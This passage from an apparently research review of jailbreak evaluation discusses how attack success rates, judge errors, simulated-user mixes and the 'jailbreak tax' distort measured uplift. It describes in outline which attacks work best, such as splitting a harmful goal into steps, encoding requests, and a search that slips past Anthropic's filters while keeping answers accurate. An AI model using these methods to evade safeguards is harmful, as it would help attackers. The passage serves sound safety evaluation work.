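In October 2026, Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, proposed a cost-aware ASR that gives less credit for slow successes. They argue that each extra query gives the system's operator another chance to notice the attack. A failed request scores 0, and a successful one scores:

1 − c(r/N)²

Here r is the number of queries after the first, N is the maximum allowed and c sets the size of the penalty. Menon and Cheng use c = 0.2, so a success on the first query scores 1, a success halfway through the query budget scores 0.95 and a success that uses the whole budget scores 0.8. The cost-aware ASR is the average score over all requests.

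On Zephyr 7B, an attack that refined its prompt over 20 rounds had nearly the same ASR as a one-step persuasion attack (60.0% and 60.8%), but their cost-aware ASRs were 48.0% and 60.8%. This is a reasonable way to separate the two. However, the refining attack's cost-aware ASR was exactly 0.8 times its ordinary ASR on all three models tested, so every success must have received the maximum penalty, and the new score did not distinguish early successes from late ones. The automated character search also ran for its full budget of 250 steps, but Menon and Cheng counted only the steps up to its best string. This partly explains why its score fell by less, 7.0 to 8.7 points.

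A penalty of this size can't replace a matched baseline. In the example with p = 1% and 90 attempts, every success would still score at least 0.8, so the cost-aware ASR would be at least 47.6%. Compared with one direct request, the useless jailbreak would appear to add more than 46 points.

### Reporting the best version of an attack

Most attacks have settings, such as the wording of a template or the number of examples in the prompt, and researchers often report the combination that worked best. A plain direct request offers no such choice, so this selection usually raises only the adversarial harm rate, which increases the measured uplift.

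Some of the increase from choosing the most successful version of a jailbreak is luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 versions on 100 requests, and every version has a true ASR of 20%, the same as the baseline. Each measured ASR has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 will be about 27% on average, so a jailbreak with no effect will seem to add about 7 points. Choosing the version on one set of requests and measuring it on another removes this bias. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues compared settings on about 15 development prompts, which they kept out of the final test.

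Even then, the result describes a well-chosen version of the attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (May 2026), Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose that researchers report the ASR of every version they test, along with the best ASR, the mean and two new measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the gap between the best and mean ASRs divided by the best, so a value near 0 means the best ASR is close to the mean. Union Coverage is the share of requests that at least one version gets the model to answer. They tested two attacks on 100 requests from HarmBench.

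| Attack and model | Versions | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant Sensitivity | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt refinement, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Prompt refinement, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Encoding, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

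For the encoding attack on Mistral 7B, the best version succeeds about five times as often as the average one. If direct requests had a harm rate of 20%, the uplift would be 61 percentage points for the best version and −4 for the average.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal agree that the best version's ASR is worth reporting, since attackers can be expected to use that version. But they point out that an attacker can also try several versions, and the best ASR leaves out every request that only the others can get answered. In their tests, counting those requests added 18 to 33 points.

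However, trying several versions also means making several attempts. The encoding attack made 36 attempts at each request, so a fair baseline would send each direct request 36 times. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal call the versions complementary because they succeed on different requests, but repeated sampling could produce much of the same pattern. With one round of refinement on Mistral 7B, the three templates had ASRs of 19%, 17% and 24%, and at least one succeeded on 48% of requests. Three independent attempts with those success rates would cover 49%. Comparing the three templates with three runs of a single template would show how much the variety adds.

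The mean also depends on which versions the researchers include. On Qwen3 0.6B, 24 of the 36 versions of the encoding attack never succeeded. Without them, the mean would be 21% instead of 7%, and the Variant Sensitivity Measure would fall from 0.86 to 0.59. A mean is therefore informative only if the researchers explain why they chose the versions they used.

### When the judge makes the same errors in both conditions

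A judge can distort the uplift even when the tester has matched the attempts and chosen the attack fairly. Let f be the false violating rate and m the false non-violating rate. If the true harm rate is H, the judge flags a share 1 − m of the harmful responses and a share f of the harmless ones:

measured rate = (1 − m)H + f(1 − H) = f + (1 − f − m)H

If f and m are the same with and without the attack, the first f cancels in the subtraction:

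measured uplift = (1 − f − m) × true uplift

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives the same factor for comparisons between models. The factor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses, so with a guessing judge even a large uplift would be measured as zero.

The judge in the latest MLCommons benchmark had a false violating rate of 37.9% and a false non-violating rate of 16.4% on responses labelled by people. Errors at these rates multiply the true uplift by 1 − 0.379 − 0.164, or 0.457, so a true uplift of 20 points would appear as about 9. Reversing the calculation would give an estimated true gap of 16.6 points for the measured gap of 7.57, but this estimate is valid only if the error rates are the same for benign and adversarial responses.

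That can't be right, because with the same error rates the judge would flag at least 37.9% of any system's responses, even if none were harmful. The measured rates were only 11.08% on direct requests and 18.65% under attack. Solving the formula for the true baseline gives an impossible −59%.

Maple and colleagues estimated the judge's errors on 859 responses to jailbreak prompts, drawn from 15 seeds, 10 attacks and 12 systems. Such responses are harder to judge than answers to direct requests, which may explain the mismatch at baseline. But the rate under attack is also below the floor implied by those errors, so the labelled responses can't have been typical of the benchmark's attacked responses either. Unless the judge missed nearly every harmful answer, its false violating rate was at most about 11% on direct requests and 19% under attack.

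The true gap is uncertain even within those limits. Suppose the false non-violating rate was 16.4% both on direct requests and under attack. If the false violating rate was 5% in both conditions, the true gap would be about 9.6 points. If it was 5% on direct requests and 15% under attack, the true gap would be about −2.4 points, meaning the jailbreaks would have made the systems slightly safer on average.

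### When the judge's errors differ

Judge errors can also hide a real uplift. Suppose an attack raises the true harm rate from 10% to 30% but makes many systems reply in code, so the share of harmful answers that the judge misses rises from 10% to 70%. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers in both cases, the measured harm rate would fall from 10.8% to 10.4%.

Even if the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, its errors can bias the measured difference between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge misses 24% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but misses 10% and wrongly flags 30% for the second system.

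Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. Under a rule-based judge, a jailbreak had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the same jailbreak had an ASR of 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Judges disagreed even more in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, who translated 50 requests into languages with little training data, sent them to three models and translated the replies back into English. A judge that searched for refusal phrases gave this attack an ASR of 96.0%, the highest of eight. Qwen3 30B, a language model following written scoring rules, gave it 2.7%, the lowest. With direct requests as the baseline, the uplift is 83 points according to the phrase search and −5 according to Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 translated the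 request instead of answering it, so the phrase search was wrong about many of them.

Qwen3's labels for the other attacks may be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues hadn't checked them against human labels, and two of the attacks used Qwen3 itself to write or select prompts. One of these, a persuasion attack, had the highest average ASR under Qwen3's labels, at 52.7%, but only 6.7% under a third judge, which was trained on human preferences. An attack built with help from a judge may become tuned to what that judge flags, so the final labels should come from a different judge.

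Repeated attempts give the judge more chances to record a false success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false violating rate of 1% would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successful after 50 attempts, if its errors were independent. Giving the baseline 50 attempts as well cancels this effect only if the judge is equally reliable in both conditions. If the false violating rate is 1% for direct requests and 2% under attack, the measured rates will be 39.5% and 63.6%, a false uplift of 24 points.

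In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they confirmed only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. One attack, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest ASR in one comparison but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed. Four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance on a balanced sample of the labelled responses. The sample left out the plain refusals that the first judge had passed as harmless, so this result doesn't measure the four judges' accuracy on all responses, and the study couldn't estimate how many harmful answers the first judge had missed.

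### Correcting the judge

If f and m are known, the tester can recover the true harm rate with the standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

H = (measured rate − f)/(1 − f − m)

To measure uplift, the tester needs to estimate f and m separately for direct requests and for jailbreaks. Using one pair of error rates for both can make the result less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Fiedler demonstrated this with two models answering biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A different method, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points,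 about 10 too many.

The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If 1 − f − m is 0.1, an error of 2 percentage points in the measured rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate, so improving the judge will help more than refining the formula.

A sound check is to have people label a random sample of responses from each condition, including some that the judge rated harmless. The labellers shouldn't know which attack or system produced each response. Several automated judges can't replace this check, because the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

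### Requests that aren't harmful

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires a definition of a harmful answer, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies seldom provide one. They checked ten political prompts against OpenAI's policy, and many only asked whether a model could do something forbidden, without giving it enough detail to do it. One asked for policy proposals but named no candidate or policy, and Llama 3 asked for more information. The ASRs above 80% reported for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are therefore poor evidence of harm.

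Subtracting a baseline removes only part of the error. Suppose 20 of 100 requests are harmless and the model always answers them, while on the other 80 a jailbreak raises the harm rate from 5% to 45%. If the tester treats all 100 requests as harmful, the measured rates are 24% and 56%, and the uplift is 32 points instead of 40. If the jailbreak wording also makes the model refuse the 20 harmless requests, the rate under attack falls to 36% and the uplift to 12 points.

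Comparisons between kinds of harm are weaker still, because testers rarely check that the requests are equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. They suggest a fair comparison could use the harmful requests people actually send to a deployed system. A higher rate for one kind of harm would then mean that the system fails more often on it in actual use.

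## How the mix of simulated users changes the result

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing a system on the requests people actually send, which is harder for whole conversations than for single questions. A tester can't replay a recorded conversation on a new model, because the user was replying to the old one. Many testers therefore use a simulated user, a language model told to play a person talking to the system. The harm rate then depends partly on which people the language model plays. Which of two systems looks safer may depend on whether the test has mostly novice attackers or more experts.

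### Building a simulated user

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical design. The benchmark measures whether chatbots support or undermine their users' wellbeing. Each simulated user has a persona, which describes the person's circumstances, a goal, which is the reason for seeking help, and a hidden adversarial goal, which is the failure it should try to provoke. Anchors give the simulated user objectives for particular turns, such as revealing an important fact, but don't specify the wording.

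In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and presses the chatbot to choose. At turn three, an anchor could have the learner mention an approaching deadline. The test is whether the chatbot still invites the learner to weigh the options. Before each message, the simulator writes a plan that the chatbot never sees. The conversation ends after six turns or when the simulator gives a stop signal, and a judge then reads the transcript.

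Testers can also generate personas in bulk. For *CompanionSafe*, a test of chatbots that act as friends or partners, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) listed 23 attributes, such as age, mood and financial situation, and combined their values into 39,000 candidates. A language model removed contradictory candidates, such as a married schoolchild, leaving 20,725. The researchers then sampled 100 personas for each of 13 kinds of harm. This method produces a wide variety of users, but there is no reason to expect real users to have these attributes in the same proportions.

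A tester makes benign and adversarial versions of one user by changing the goal and keeping the rest of the persona. Suppose the persona is a tenant angry about a noisy neighbour. The benign version asks for help with a firm letter of complaint. The adversarial version asks for a message that will frighten the neighbour, and is told to keep trying after a refusal. These two differ in both intent and persistence. A third version, which asks for the frightening message but gives up when refused, would separate the two effects.

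### What has to stay the same

The difference in harm rates between the adversarial and benign versions shows the effect of adversarial behaviour only if the topic, conversation length, simulator model and judge stay the same.

Conversation length affects the measured harm rate, as repeated attempts do, because testers usually count a conversation as harmful if any response in it is harmful. If each response has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, the measured harm rate will be 5.5 percentage points higher for an attacker who continues for six turns than for a benign user who leaves after three, even if the attacker's messages have no effect.

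Liao and colleagues ran the same 1,300 settings at four conversation lengths. Across ten models, the average harm rate rose from 9.80% with one turn to 28.14% with seven. The increase was about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 35 for Qwen3-32B, so no single correction for length would work for every model. All their simulated users applied pressure, so the results don't show how much the harm rate would rise in long conversations with benign users.

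A stopping rule can accidentally make benign and adversarial conversations differ in length. Benign users tend to stop when they have what they want, while attackers stop when they succeed or run out of turns. The simplest fix is to give both the same fixed number of turns. A tester who wants conversations to end naturally can report the harm rate per response as well as per conversation.

Changing the simulator model can reverse the sign of the uplift. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) tested medical chatbots with 466 patient questions, each followed by three turns of pressure from a simulated attacker. The first turn is the original question, so it can serve as the baseline.

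| Chatbot | Simulator | Harm rate, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | 31.8% | 28.3% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.8% | 49.4% | unreliable |

With GPT-4o mini as the attacker, the two chatbots had similar baselines, but by turn 4 the uplift was −27.7 points for the Claude chatbot and 44.0 points for the other. The Claude chatbot increasingly pointed out the manipulation, which may explain why its harm rate fell. With Claude as the attacker, however, the Claude chatbot's uplift at turn 2 was 16.6 points, compared with −3.5 when GPT-4o mini was the attacker. Anyone using only GPT-4o mini, the weaker simulator, would have concluded that pressure made the Claude chatbot safer.

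The last cell is unreliable because the Claude simulator often refused to play an attacker. It refused in 7.9% of second turns and 53.9% of fourth turns, and the software sent these refusals to the chatbot as if a patient had written them. A simulator that stops playing its role usually makes the system under test look safer. Discarding these conversations can cause a different bias if the simulator refuses most often on the most dangerous topics. A tester who discards a conversation should therefore discard its benign counterpart too.

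The judge also needs the same information in both conditions. Sheoran and Hao showed their judge only the latest message and response. This is enough to judge the answer to a first question, but the judge could misjudge a later answer that depends on an earlier request.

### How much difference pressure makes

The adversarial instructions in ImpactBench had little measurable effect. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran 48 scenarios with and without them, three times on each of three models, for 432 conversations in each condition. The judge found failures in 35.9% of conversations without the instructions and 39.8% with them, a difference of 3.9 percentage points (95% interval from −3.7 to 12.0).

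They call this result inconclusive, and the interval includes anything from a small reduction to a substantial increase. Its width implies a standard error of about 4 points, so the effect would have to be about 11 points or more for a test of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 48 scenarios covered only 12 behaviours, and adding behaviours would probably narrow the interval more than adding repetitions. A chatbot can also fail in ImpactBench without giving a harmful answer, by omitting something helpful, such as encouraging a student to think.

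Dividing a harmful objective into steps had a much larger effect in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026), which studied how chatbots help malicious users do more than they could alone. Guo, Xu and Ritter started with harmful requests from existing test sets. They kept or rewrote those that needed real help from a model, aimed at something usable and naturally divided into at least three stages. They turned each one into a plan with a persona that specified the user's skill, motives and gaps in knowledge. They then tested three models on 132 objectives, presenting each objective once as a single message and once as a conversation in which a simulated user followed the plan.

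| Model | Harm rate, one message | Harm rate, conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.85% | 86.36% | 76.5 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.76% | 42.42% | 41.7 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.00% | 14.39% | 14.4 points |

The malicious plans in the full collection average 4.2 steps, so a conversation gives a model about four times as many opportunities to produce something harmful as a single message does. The extra opportunities alone explain little of the gap, because four independent attempts at Qwen3 4B's single-message rate would give a harm rate of about 3%, far below 42%. Dividing the objective into steps probably caused most of the gap, since each step can look less harmful than the whole. The results apply to objectives that divide easily, because the selection removed the rest.

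The collection also contains benign scenarios, most of them based on requests from a separate test set of harmless questions that sound sensitive. These scenarios are useful for checking whether a safeguard refuses too much, but they would make a poor baseline for uplift because they differ from the adversarial scenarios in topic as well as intent.

Users can also be difficult without being malicious. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) presents StressSim, a user simulator for testing customer-service agents. One part tracks which of the customer's goals are complete, another plans the next move, and a third writes the message. The system tries different plans and keeps those that make the agent fail most often without changing what the customer wants.

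The validity checks test whether the simulated customer gave the agent all the information it needed, and whether the customer's behaviour was natural, consistent, not too repetitive and directed at the goal. Sharma and colleagues discard conversations that fail and rerun them. On retail tasks with the model Kimi K2.6, 92% of StressSim's first attempts passed, compared with 60% for a hand-designed customer who wandered off topic. The agent completed 55.2% of tasks with a standard simulated customer and 27.2% with StressSim.

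These are failed tasks rather than harmful answers, but safety tests need similar checks. A simulated attacker may drift into a harmless request or never reach the harmful one, and the system would get credit for resisting an attack that didn't happen. StressSim also used up to 20 practice conversations per task to find the agent's weak points, so its results are closer to a worst case than to what the average difficult customer would produce.

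### Simulated users and real ones

The most direct evidence on realism also comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

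The simulators were too cooperative. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and to complain less than people when the agent made a mistake. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In a small experiment, telling one simulator about these differences made some of its behaviour more human but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

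Simulators can err in either direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, and grouped the tasks by how often an agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Part of this pattern may be chance, because the tasks were grouped by the same simulated results that are being compared with the human ones.

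The average success rate over all tasks avoids that problem. It was 50% for the simulator, by design, compared with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's rate was about right for the first group and 11 points too high for the second. In a separate test on all 115 retail tasks, changing the simulator model moved the success rate by up to 9 points.

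Neither study compared simulated attackers with real ones, so the measured jailbreak uplift could be too high or too low. A polite simulated attacker that gives up easily would make a system look safer than it is. One that never gets tired and has a list of manipulation tactics may be more dangerous than most real attackers. A simulated benign user that explains itself clearly probably causes fewer misunderstandings than a real person would, which could make the benign harm rate too low.

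The choice of simulator should therefore depend on the purpose of the test. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had experts rate six candidates and chose the most realistic overall. Liao and colleagues chose the simulator that produced the highest harm rate. That makes sense for finding weaknesses, but the resulting rate shouldn't be read as the risk from a typical user. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a subset of the tasks to check whether the systems still rank in the same order.

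### A weighted average

Even perfectly realistic users have to be combined in some proportion. If a share w₁ of the users are of type 1, with harm rate H₁, and so on, the overall harm rate is:

H = w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + … + wₖHₖ

The weights add up to 1. They belong to the test, whereas the harm rates depend on the system.

Take two imaginary models, A and B, unrelated to the earlier pair. Both have a baseline harm rate of 2%.

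| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate with novice attackers | 5% | 12% |
| Harm rate with expert attackers | 40% | 20% |
| Uplift with 90% novices and 10% experts | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |
| Uplift with half of each | 20.5 points | 14 points |

With 90% novices, A's harm rate under attack is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%, which is 6.5 points above the baseline. A looks safer than B when most attackers are novices, but less safe when half are experts.

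The models have equal uplift when the share of experts, e, satisfies 5 + 35e = 12 + 8e, which gives e = 7/27, or about 26%. Their ASRs are equal at the same share because both models have the same baseline. If B's baseline were 5% instead, the uplifts would be equal at about 15% experts, but the ASRs would still be equal at about 26%.

The share of experts at which the models tie also changes if some harmful answers do more damage than others. If one harmful answer to an expert counts as much as ten harmful answers to novices, A becomes the more dangerous model once experts make up about 3% of attackers.

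### Reweighting, user types and the worst case

Reweighting lets a tester estimate the harm rate for different mixes of users from the same test. The tester measures the rate separately for each type of user, then averages the rates, weighting each by that type's share of the population of interest. Rare types of user can therefore make up a larger share of the test than of the population.

Suppose a tester can run 200 conversations with model A and wants the overall harm rate for a population of 90% novices and 10% experts. Copying those proportions gives 180 novices and 20 experts, with a margin of error of ±3.6 points for the overall rate and ±21 points for experts. Using 100 of each and reweighting to the 90/10 mix gives ±4.0 points overall and ±10 for experts. The overall estimate becomes slightly less precise, but the estimate for experts, the group that A handles worst, becomes about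 twice as precise.

Reweighting can't correct for a type of user that the test left out, or for a persona that doesn't behave like the people it represents. Readers can reweight the results themselves only if a report gives the harm rate for each type of user, not just the pooled rate. The proportions they use needn't be exact. For example, someone who thinks that between 1% and 10% of attackers are experts can conclude that A has the lower harm rate, because the two rates are equal when 26% of attackers are experts.

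Worst-case reporting uses the highest harm rate of any user type, here 40% for A and 20% for B. This suits harms so severe that one success is too many, and it doesn't require guessing what share of users each type makes up. The result still depends on which types the tester included. With many small groups, the highest measured rate will also be partly due to chance, so the worst group needs a second test with new conversations.

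### How common malicious users are

Usage studies and threat reports contain a lot of information about misuse, but they don't provide the weights for the mix of users. They count different things, usually without a suitable total for calculating shares. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites OpenAI's figures of about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users and 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. These figures show how much people use ChatGPT, but not what share of that use is malicious.

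Account bans are easier to count. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes totals for each half-year.

| Period | Accounts banned |
|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million |

The last total is almost eight times the one before, but malicious use didn't necessarily grow eightfold. Anthropic can also ban people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country (Anthropic, 2026), and better detection or more users could also raise the total. Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts alongside these totals, so readers can't calculate a rate. Even a rate would leave out attackers who escaped detection and include some innocent people. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026.

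Threat reports describe particular operations in detail, but companies choose notable cases. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), notes that attackers typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models. One company may therefore see only part of an operation, and that part may look harmless.

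The mix among attackers can also change quickly. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible impact. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Still, a tester who fixed the weights in early 2025 would have reason to revise them.

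Their results also cast some doubt on dividing attackers into novices and experts. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one). The highest-risk accounts differed from the others in the kind of help they sought, especially for work inside a network they had already broken into. For cyberattacks, testers may do better to define user types by what the attacker is trying to do.

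Counting jailbreak attempts would probably overstate how many users are malicious. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. The survey measured whether people had ever done this, so it can't give the share of conversations that contain a jailbreak attempt.

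Proportions also vary between products. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations with five chatbots, roughly 3% to 4% of conversations with Perplexity were toxic, compared with 11% to 13% of those with Grok. Toxic language isn't the same as malicious intent, but the gap suggests that weights from one product shouldn't be applied to another. Until better data exist, it is sensible to report results for several plausible mixes and say where the ranking changes.

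### Harm to people who weren't looking for it

The benign baseline also depends on the mix of simulated users, because ordinary users can receive harmful answers without trying to. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, found that 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

Software development and similar technical work made up about 40% of conversations but accounted for very little of the risk. If that 40% accounted for none, the rate in the remaining conversations would be about 0.13%. A coding assistant and a general chatbot built on the same model could have different baselines, and different uplifts from the same attack, because their users talk about different subjects.

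In Sheoran and Hao's tests of GPT-4.1 mini on medical questions, the harm rate for questions that invited a diagnosis rose from 69.7% before any pressure to 84.8% after it. For questions about health misinformation, it rose from 15.0% to 83.8%. The overall uplift therefore depends heavily on the proportion of each type of question.

| Share of diagnosis questions | Baseline | Harm rate under attack | Uplift |
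|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.5% | 83.9% | 63.4 points |
| 50% | 42.4% | 84.3% | 42.0 points |
| 90% | 64.2% | 84.7% | 20.5 points |

The harm rate under attack hardly changes as diagnosis questions replace the others, but the uplift falls by two-thirds. A hospital whose patients mostly ask for diagnoses would see a small uplift because the chatbot gives most of them a harmful answer even without an attack. Reweighting only the attackers would miss this, so a tester has to apply the same mix of topics to both the adversarial and benign conditions.

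A user's history can change the baseline even when the question stays the same. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent direct harmful requests to chatbots with and without memories of earlier, harmless conversations, such as ones about hobbies and work. GPT-4o's harm rate was 14.5% without memories and between 24.5% and 29.3% with them, depending on the memory system. The memories seem to make a harmful request look more innocent, for example when a question about starting fires comes from someone who enjoys hiking.

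Adding memories changed harm rates enough to alter the models' ranking. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the second-lowest harm rate of five models without memories (9.0%), but the highest with one of the memory systems (30.9%). A tester who simulates only new users would underestimate the baseline harm rate for regular users and might choose the wrong model for them.

Pooling all ordinary users can hide such differences. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies ChatGPT data to other chatbots and treats users of all ages alike when estimating how many conversations draw undesired responses. It warns that both simplifications may conceal variation. Age seems to matter. In ImpactBench, which has a teenage and an adult version of each scenario, chatbots encouraged dependence more often with the simulated teenagers and supported independent reasoning less often. A baseline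 from adults alone would therefore poorly represent a product that many teenagers use.

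## From harmful answers to real capability

A harm rate counts harmful answers, so even a perfectly measured one doesn't show how much an attacker can do with them. An answer that breaks a developer's rules may be wrong, be no better than what a search engine finds, or require skills the attacker doesn't have. A jailbreak that raises the harm rate by 30 percentage points might leave attackers no more capable. Researchers have studied the effect on capability by checking whether jailbroken answers are correct, running trials with people, and modelling attacks they couldn't ethically stage.

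### The jailbreak tax

Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and nobody should test them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using harmless questions with known answers, including 1,000 school maths problems and 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions. The experiment had four steps:

1. Measure how accurately the unrestricted model answers the questions.
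2. Make the model refuse that subject, either by instructing it to or by training it on examples of refusals.
3. Apply a jailbreak and record how often the model answers instead of refusing.
4. Measure the accuracy of those answers and compare it with the unrestricted model's.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model has lost:

tax = (unrestricted accuracy − jailbroken accuracy)/unrestricted accuracy

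Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the school maths problems when unrestricted, and refused 99.6% of them after an instruction not to do maths. Nikolić and colleagues then tried eight attacks. Adding a contrary instruction, retraining the model and filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy little or not at all. Attacks in which a second model rewrites the prompt reduced it far more, in the worst case to about 8%, a tax of 91%. The highest tax in any of the maths tests was 92%. Since the first three methods restored nearly all the accuracy, the losses came from the jailbreaks and not from the refusal training.

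The same thing happened with real safeguards. The researchers reworded maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. Two rewriting attacks then got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% across the attacks. Odd wording alone could have caused some of that loss, so the researchers also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that form.

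An attack's success rate was a poor guide to its tax, so ASR can rank attacks in the wrong order. Take two hypothetical jailbreaks against a model that is 90% accurate when unrestricted. The first gets an answer to 95% of requests but has a tax of 90%, so only 9% of its answers are right and the attacker gets a correct answer to 8.6% of requests. The second gets an answer to only 20% of requests but has no tax, so the attacker gets a correct answer to 18%. The second jailbreak therefore yields about twice as many correct answers with about a fifth of the ASR. It is also easier to use, because the first produces about ten wrong answers for every right one, and a novice may not be able to tell them apart.

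Jailbreak taxes on different kinds of question aren't directly comparable. Llama 3.1 70B got 79.2% of the four-option biology questions right when unrestricted. If a jailbreak left the model guessing, it would still get 25% right, a tax of 68%. On maths problems without answer options, the tax could approach 100%.

### A smaller tax on stronger models

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. They applied each jailbreak to harmless science questions from five benchmarks and used the best of ten prompting styles, as a determined attacker might. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, lost 7.7%.

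Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The mix of attacks may explain the disagreement, because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, and stronger models are better at decoding it. In the transcripts Zhu and colleagues examined for one benchmark, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79).

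A jailbreak tax also compares a model only with its own performance without a jailbreak. But an attacker would prefer a strong model that loses a little accuracy when jailbroken to a weaker model that loses none. On all five benchmarks, Opus 4.6 answered more questions correctly when jailbroken than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Averages over many jailbreaks can mislead too, because most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current filters. The jailbreak that evaded them most reliably, an automated search for text that confuses the filter, reduced accuracy by less than 5% on each of the three models that had the filters. It got past the filter on at least 23 of 25 harmful prompts per model. The filter would probably also have passed an answer in which the model itself refused, so this isn't a harm rate.

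Some tax remains on harder tasks. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 carried out a task over many steps, it lost 40% on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This seems right, because an attacker can choose whichever working jailbreak does the least damage to the answers.

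### Trials with people

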